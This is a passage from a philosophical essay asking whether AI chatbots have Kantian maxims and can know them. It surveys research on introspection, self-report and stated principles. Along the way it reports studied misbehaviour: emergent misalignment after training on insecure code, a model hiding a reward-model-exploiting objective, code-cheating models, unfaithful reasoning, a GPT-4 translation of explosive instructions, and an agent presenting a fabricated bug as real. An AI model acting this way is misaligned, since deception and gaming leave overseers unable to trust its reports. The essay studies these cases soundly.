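The experiment does not identify the general change behind the models' behavior. The models may have acquired a principle of harming people, or of not caring whether they do. Or they may have taken on the persona of an assistant that would hand over flawed code without warning the user. Wilder, in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?*, suggests asking whether a model infers its own "type" from cues in its training and in the conversation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, in which case the model may have lost a good principle without gaining a bad one. The educational control is evidence against a crude version of this explanation, since it shows that repeated exposure to insecure code is not enough to erode the earlier training. It does not show what replaced that training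 in the models that did change.

The resemblance to Kant's fundamental disposition is also limited. Kant thought that a person's disposition governs all his maxims, and that he has to change it himself. Betley and colleagues changed their models from outside, with examples from a single narrow field. A character that can be changed so easily may be real, but it is more like a habit than the first ground of all one's maxims.

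### Coherent preferences and changes of wording

Mazeika and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They report that language models have coherent value systems that emerge in training and amount to more than an echo of biases in the data. They elicit a model's preferences between outcomes and compute utilities from them. Coherence is what makes this possible. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C, since otherwise no set of numbers could represent its preferences. They also look for a more demanding property, that the utility of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For an even chance of A or B, this means that

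U(gamble) = ½U(A) + ½U(B).

Random answers would be very unlikely to fit such a pattern, so a good fit is evidence that something underlies the answers. Daily Nous also mentions an Anthropic report of consistent behavioural preferences in Claude.

But a preference between outcomes is not yet a maxim, because it leaves out what someone would do to get the outcome they prefer. The honest merchant and the merchant who cares about his reputation might both prefer a thriving shop to a failing one, yet differ in how they would pursue it. A model may also choose one way in a questionnaire and act differently when it is selling a kettle. To find out, we would have to see whether it acts on the same preferences in ordinary conversations, where nobody has asked it to compare anything.

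Small changes of wording can also change what a model does. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added the sentence "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Their behavioural definition then implies, absurdly, that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make C-4, because guaranteeing that the user already knew how changed what GPT-4 did.

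Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have registered what the French text was about until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case its principle stayed the same and it refused as soon as it had the relevant information. Alternatively, it may have registered this from the start, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The difference matters to a Kantian because, on the second explanation, the model will help people make explosives as long as nobody names them.

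We could check by telling GPT-4 the subject of the text in another way, for example by giving it the title in English without saying what the user knows. If it refuses however it learns the subject, the first explanation is probably right. If it refuses after some phrasings but not after others that carry the same information, we have reason to doubt that it has a determinate principle about explosives. Ward and colleagues warn that language models' replies can depend on the prompt in subtle ways, so this is a serious possibility. But a single change of response after an informative sentence is weak evidence that GPT-4 lacks such a principle, since people also change their minds when they learn something relevant.

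*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that current methods do not reliably identify beliefs, desires and intentions from a network's internal states, and proposes starting from behaviour.

The evidence on coherence and the evidence on wording are compatible if determinacy varies by subject. A model may have a firm principle about explosives, a weaker one about flattery, and none about which of two equally good kettles to name. Humans are probably uneven in this way too, but most have firmer views about lying to customers than about mugs. The persona is then the best candidate, but it has an underlying intention only where its conduct holds steady under changes that carry no new information. We would have to establish such steadiness separately for honesty about products before we could test the maxim behind recommending the loud kettle.

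### Whether the maxim must be freely adopted

A Kantian may accept all this and still deny that the chatbot has a maxim. For Kant, a person's maxims are principles he has freely adopted, which is why we can blame him for them. Engineers gave the chatbot its principles by adjusting the numbers in a network, and it could not have declined them. On this view, the chatbot has regularities in its behaviour, as a river does, but no maxims. Shanahan and colleagues come close to this view when they say that a chatbot does not act for itself.

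O'Neill's definition requires an underlying intention to control more specific intentions, but not to be freely adopted. So we could identify the chatbot's principle and ask whether it would work as a universal law, just as we can assess a company's rules without deciding whether the company has free will. But we could not blame the chatbot or say that it ought to obey Kant's command.

The objection also relies on one of the hardest parts of Kant's theory. Human characters have causes too, including parents and schools. Kant replies that people choose their fundamental disposition outside time. If that reply works, nothing we could observe in a machine would show whether it had made such a choice.

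On a more modest and stronger version of the objection, a principle is an agent's own maxim only if the agent can give it up for a reason, for example on seeing that it fails the universal law test. Suppose a customer tells the chatbot that nobody would trust recommendations if every chatbot misdescribed kettles, and the chatbot becomes honest for the rest of the conversation. To test whether it responded to the reason or merely to the pressure, we could have another customer argue just as insistently that honesty about kettles harms shops. If the chatbot gives way to both, it is pliable, and we should not credit it with having changed its mind.

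Even if a chatbot passes this check, its change of principle may exist only in the conversation and be gone when the next customer arrives, a problem that people do not have. The more lasting principle belongs to the model and normally changes only when engineers retrain it. The persona that can respond to a customer's reasons is therefore short-lived, and its response normally leaves the model unchanged. A chatbot that recorded its conclusions and acted on them with later customers would come closer to what this version of the objection requires.

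### Machines that apply the universal law test

Some researchers have designed machines to reason as Kant recommends. Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) formalises Kantian ethics in dyadic deontic logic, a logic for obligations that hold under given conditions. The system runs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks whether conclusions follow from premises. In Singh's own tests of faithfulness to the philosophical literature, it does better than two earlier attempts to automate Kantian ethics.

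A theorem prover can apply the test more consistently than a person who needs money, but only to a maxim that somebody has put into its language. The Kantian machines that Powers (2006) and Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) proposed also need somebody to supply the maxim, and the problem of relevant descriptions arises before the maxim is stated. A prover can derive a contradiction from the principle of misdescribing kettles in order to sell them, but not from the principle of recommending what the shop stocks, even if the recommendation misdescribes a kettle.

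This isn't a flaw in the logic, and such a system may help someone who already knows her maxim. Connecting it to the shop's chatbot would be harder, because something has to supply the maxim for each reply. If the shop supplies it, the prover tests the shop's account of what its chatbot is doing. If the language model writes it, the prover tests a sentence the model generated, which may not describe the principle that guides its replies.

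## Whether an AI system could know its underlying intention

Suppose the shop's chatbot does have a determinate underlying intention to misdescribe kettles in order to sell them. If it could report this intention correctly, we could apply the universal law test to its report. It might know its intention in three ways. It might have access to its internal states and find the intention there. It might infer the intention from its conduct, as Kant thought people must infer their fundamental disposition. Or it might commit itself to a principle and know the principle because it had adopted it, as Moran says of someone who decides to go to a party.

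Each route may work for one kind of state and fail for another. While the chatbot praises the shop's kettle, the idea of quietness may be active in its network as a passing state. Its plan to name that kettle is a specific intention. Its principle of misdescribing kettles to make a sale is its underlying intention, and the universal law test applies only to this. Most experiments on self-knowledge in language models concern passing states and specific intentions.

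### What counts as access

People know whether they are hungry without watching how fast they eat. Philosophers call this privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger to explain why such access matters for language models. A model's report about itself might depend on internal states that outsiders cannot see, or it might only repeat what anyone could infer from the text.

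Comşa and Shanahan set a lower standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). On their definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its temperature setting is high or low. This setting controls how often the program picks less probable words.

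Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a man who wakes up and reads his temperature off a thermometer has not introspected. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. To apply this standard, they had four models write factual, neutral or crazy sentences at many different sampling temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Their reports were no more accurate than chance, and no more accurate than other models' judgments of their temperature.

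A temperature setting is not an intention, and it is closer to a passing state than to a principle. But the argument of Song and colleagues applies to intentions too, because it explains when a chatbot's report about itself deserves more weight than a bystander's. It does not rule out the other two ways a chatbot could know its intention. Testing the maxim of misdescribing kettles requires having the right maxim, and the result is the same whether the chatbot found it by looking inward or by reading its old conversations.

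### Planted concepts and forced words

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect ideas planted in them. While a model reads and writes, its network holds long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model read a request to talk about a certain word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that stood for bread. He then told the model that he might plant a thought, added such a pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a planted thought.

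Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey planted the pattern at the place and strength that worked best. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a planted thought, identify the idea, and notice the thought before writing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own reply. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to find anything. When Lindsey planted the patterns during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", it did not say "yes" more often, so the patterns were not simply pushing it towards agreement.

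The model failed in most trials. In one trial where the planted word was "ocean", it denied any planted thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the pattern.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar ability in an open model, Qwen-32B. The model normally denied that anyone had planted a concept, although its activations showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. It was still poor at identifying which of nine concepts they had planted. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about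 the concept, out of a possible 3.2 or so if the nine were equally likely.

Planting a concept is an unnatural way to produce a mental state, so these results might not apply to states that arise by themselves. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that they do apply, because the parts of a network that detect planted anomalies also help it report signals of its own. But these are all passing states. A planted idea of bread does not guide anything, and a model does not learn what it was trying to do by noticing that idea.

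Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more closely on whether a model can know a specific intention. He asked a model what word came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally called the word an accident. If he had planted the pattern for bread before the forced word, the model was more likely to claim that it had intended the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Planting the pattern afterwards had no such effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on a trace of what it was about to say. With this ability, the shop's chatbot might know that it meant to name the shop's kettle and still not know why. Its explanation could be as unreliable as those of the people in Lund who gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

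### Representations a model can put into words

A model can report its underlying intention by access only if the network contains that intention in a form the model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for finding such forms. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to output that word now or later, averaging across a thousand texts. Comparing a model's activations with these patterns gives a list of words the model is ready to output, whether or not it does.

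When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" was high on the list just before it answered. They replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model answered "rugby". A model can report only a small part of what it represents. When the researchers split the patterns for various concepts, the part that the model could put into words typically made up 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping this part moved the new answer into the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the much larger remainder. Anthropic notes in its summary that Claude still conversed normally without these representations, although it lost its more complex reasoning. A chatbot could therefore recommend kettles fluently without representing its reasons in a form that it could report.

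In a simple example from Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 correctly used the past tense when continuing a passage, but "past" was not on the list of words it was ready to say. The word appeared on the list when the model was asked when the events took place. O'Neill's host similarly fills the kettle without thinking about making her visitor welcome, but can give that as her purpose when asked. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can see the tense of a passage on the page, while the host's purpose is not visible in this way.

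The method has also detected something closer to an underlying intention. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the software that rated its replies, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on its list as it began its replies, even to neutral questions such as what 17 times 23 is, but never appeared in a comparison model. In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when users made ordinary requests for code.

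A trained objective can thus leave a lasting trace in a form the model could report. But here the researchers read the trace while the model concealed its objective. A list of words is also far from being a maxim, which combines an act, the circumstances and an end. "Reward" and "bias" fit both a principle of exploiting biases to gain rewards and a principle of refusing rewards that come from bias. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show how the concepts combine.

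### Reports of trained dispositions

Researchers can also give a model a disposition and then ask the model about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), as Lindsey describes it, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky decisions and then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered that they were risk-seeking, although the training examples never called the choices risky and the conversation contained no examples for them to consult.

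A taste for risk controls many particular choices, so this report concerns something much closer to an underlying intention than a planted idea of bread is. But a taste for risk is still only a tendency, because it does not include the purpose of taking the risks. Two gamblers may both seek risk, one to pay for an operation and the other for the thrill.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured how much detail such reports can contain. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats. The two options always differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had five random weights between −100 and 100 that fixed how much he cared about each feature. He preferred the option with the higher score:

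score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅,

where each *a* is a feature of the option, measured on a common scale, and each *w* is its weight. If Macbeth had a weight of 60 for ceiling height and −80 for floor area, he would like small flats with high ceilings. The models saw 50 choices by each character during training but never saw the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models to report the weights, in conversations where the models could not see any of their choices. They compared these reports with the weights that best explained the models' choices. The correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without the training on choices, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result. After further training on correct reports about half of the characters, the correlation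 for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlation for preferences that the researchers had not planted also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

These weights lie between a specific and an underlying intention. They control which flat the model picks for Macbeth and stay the same when the flats change, so they would pass the variation test. But they describe how Macbeth compares flats, not why he wants one. They also belong to Macbeth, only one of the hundred characters the model has learned to play.

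Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on choices may have given the models a habit of choosing in a certain way and a separate habit of describing themselves as choosing that way. A boy who grows up among careful people may become careful and learn to call himself careful without ever noticing his own behavior. His description is true, but he might keep giving it after becoming careless.

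We can therefore ask whether a model's description of itself changes when its conduct does. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers. These models predicted their answers better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when the researchers changed their behaviour. This is evidence about specific intentions only, since a model could silently work out its answer and then describe it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a similar result for broader dispositions. Models that had become harmful through narrow training described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after further training corrected their behaviour. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia but weaker and less consistent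 in models trained on code.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat Plunkett's experiment, with mixed success, on Qwen3 models of several sizes using the same 100 characters. Even small models quickly learned to make the right choices, but only the model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) reported the planted preferences faithfully. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well but scored below zero for faithfulness. A model can therefore learn to act on a preference without becoming able to report it.

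According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), this kind of self-awareness gets worse when the trained behaviour appears only after a trigger. The chatbot in the shop misdescribes kettles only when its instructions tell it which kettle to recommend. If someone asks it about honesty without those instructions, it may correctly describe how it behaves without them.

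Lindsey also mentions an older test by Laine and colleagues that comes close to what a Kantian would ask. They gave models a situation to which two rules applied equally well and asked them to predict which one they would follow. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

### Explanations that do not match the process

When nobody has planted a disposition, it is harder to check a model's account of itself, but researchers can sometimes trace how it reached an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one series of steps to estimate that the sum was around 92, and another to work out that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 must end in 5. It combined these results to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding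 the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

A model that misdescribes how it adds is mistaken about a passing process, not an intention. A shopper who adds up her bill knows that she means to get the total right, although she knows nothing about what her neurons are doing. The example therefore does not show that models are wrong about their aims. It does suggest that when a model has no access to the process, its explanations come from texts in which people explain how to add. People have also written many explanations of why a shop assistant recommended a product, and few of these mention that the shop wanted to get rid of it.

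Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can still have this problem. Researchers can check by adding a hint about the answer to the question and, if the hint changes the model's answer, looking for it in the reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues cite the work of Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), as evidence that written reasoning does not always include the factors that drove the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another sign of the problem, which is that a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better in that study but were still not entirely faithful.

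When a model follows a hint but leaves it out of its stated reasoning, the omission is evidence about a specific intention, the intention to give this answer for this reason. It is evidence about an underlying intention only if the model follows hints on many subjects and regularly leaves them out. A principle of answering as the questioner suggests would then explain the model's conduct better than its stated reasoning does. Plunkett and colleagues also point out that these studies look at what models mention without being asked. A model that leaves out a hint might still report it if asked.

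### Inference from conduct

If the chatbot cannot find its principle by looking inward, it might infer the principle from what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models can predict their own conduct. In nine sets of tests, they measured how often twelve models did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, lie, or cheat on a task, and how these rates varied between situations. They counted three frontier models twice among the twelve, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They then compared the measured rates with several kinds of prediction.

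| Who makes the prediction | What the predictor sees | Average correlation with conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
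| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models could learn something from their own records, but an outside model learned more from the same records. The models' answers about themselves matched other models' behavior almost as well as their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models had a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than knowledge of themselves. They found no clear improvement in self-reports among frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, although their data do not rule out a small one.

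The one consistent effect of asking the models about themselves was that they gave rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Kant's warning that people flatter themselves seems to apply to models too. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found something similar with questionnaires, where higher self-ratings on several traits generally went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

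Weber might know that his principle is to lie for money without knowing how often he will lie next year. But Blandfort and Pawar's correlations measure whether a model can predict which situations will bring out a behaviour, and someone who knows his own principle should be able to do that. If Weber's principle is to lie when he needs money and will be believed, he can at least predict that he will lie more often to strangers than to his banker.

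Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation. A property of a single reply may be present in the computation that produces it, so the model can learn to report that property. A tendency that appears across thousands of conversations may not be present in any one of these computations, because it exists only in the network as a whole. If this is right, a model has the most access to its passing states and the least to its underlying intentions. The model that hid its objective is a partial exception, since "reward" and "bias" kept appearing as it began to reply. But researchers had trained it to have that objective, and ordinary tendencies may leave no such trace.

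A model could also try the variation test on itself by working through many invented versions of a situation. Blandfort and Pawar ran a similar test by writing new scenarios and observing what models did. Conduct in the new scenarios correlated with conduct in the original situations at only 0.14, although the figure was 0.56 for one set, which included scenarios about blackmail and leaks. An invented case may differ from the real one in a detail that affects the model's conduct, so the variation test can go wrong even when someone observes the conduct instead of imagining it.

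Inference is still enough for the universal law test if it leads to the right principle. The chatbot might notice from the records of its conversations that it names the shop's kettle even to customers who ask for a quiet one. The shop's accountant could notice this too, and the evidence suggests we should trust her account more than the chatbot's.

### Whether a model can commit itself to a principle

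Outside Hartung's door, Weber could know his maxim by deciding what it would be. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot for honest advice, and it replies that it will describe every kettle accurately. A person may forget a vow, but the chatbot's promise stays in the text and can influence everything it writes afterwards.

Words that someone else inserts into a chatbot's reply can influence it in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options on which people reasonably disagree, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then made its reply start by choosing the option it did not prefer. In 88 per cent of cases it went on to argue for that option, and it never argued for the one it preferred. The word "BUT" became prominent among the words it was ready to say, but it did not voice the objection. When they forced it to state a factual error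 or to get a fictional person's preference wrong, it defended the mistake only 3 per cent of the time.

This result supports one part of the idea of commitment, because a statement in the conversation can govern what follows even against an existing preference. But the model had not made the statement, so the statement governed its reply without any decision by the model. Suppose our chatbot would follow whichever promise somebody had inserted, whether to be honest or to push the shop's kettle. Its underlying intention would then be to continue as its replies have begun, and the promise of honesty would only be a specific intention.

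Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues links statements of principle to conduct more closely. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks and asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do. They trained it to answer with reflections based on ethical principles that Anthropic had written for its models. They trained it only on these reflections, not on the tasks. They then tested the model in other situations without asking it to reflect.

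In one test, Haiku had to take over from a software agent that had secretly created a bug after failing to find one, and report on the work. Responses were scored from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. After Haiku was trained to state principles, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the activation patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but made no difference in the original model. So training the model to state principles changed how it acted, through its representations of what it might say.

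A second test gave the model professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive users. The training reduced its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the patterns for ethical words raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score to 0.48. The difference between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

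Even the first result does not show that Haiku committed itself to honesty, because Anthropic chose the principles and its researchers changed the network. Similarly, a child whose parents make him recite the reasons for honesty may become more honest without deciding anything. But the experiment does remove one reason to think that a language model cannot commit itself to a principle, which is that its statements of principle might have no connection with its conduct.

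Blandfort and Pawar had less success when they trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behavior. A commitment should also change behavior, but by making it match what was stated.

### How to tell whether a stated principle governs

The chatbot's promise to describe every kettle accurately would count as a commitment if it controlled the chatbot's later recommendations. Several comparisons would help show whether it does.

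1. We can compare conversations in which the chatbot makes the promise with otherwise similar ones in which it does not. If it is equally honest in both, the promise may describe its conduct correctly but has not changed it.
2. We can delete the promise halfway through a conversation. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests of this kind on written reasoning, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it to see whether the answer changes. If the chatbot then starts to misdescribe kettles, the promise had been keeping it honest.
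3. We can make honesty costly, for example by strengthening the shop's instruction or having a customer say that she will buy elsewhere. A promise that holds only when nothing opposes it does not control much.
4. We can put the opposite promise in the chatbot's mouth. If it disowns those words and stays honest, its principle does not depend merely on what stands in the conversation.

The delay between the promise and the test also matters. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), eleven models stated their intentions and then acted in a single turn. That design can show whether stated intentions match immediate conduct, but a commitment should still hold twenty questions later, when the customer is asking about a different product and nobody has mentioned honesty recently.

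If the chatbot passed these tests, it would know one of its principles in roughly the way Moran describes. Its statement that it will describe kettles honestly would be true because making the statement helped to make it true, and the chatbot would not have needed to examine its activations or its record. This knowledge would be as fallible as that of the man with the deposit, who sincerely decided to keep the money safe and then spent it. The knowledge would also normally end with the conversation. If the chatbot kept a note of its promise for later customers, the shop could edit the note.

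Even an effective promise applies only to what the chatbot does after making it. If the customer asks why it recommended the loud kettle ten minutes earlier, the chatbot has to access its earlier intention or infer it, and it may give the sort of explanation that shop assistants usually give.
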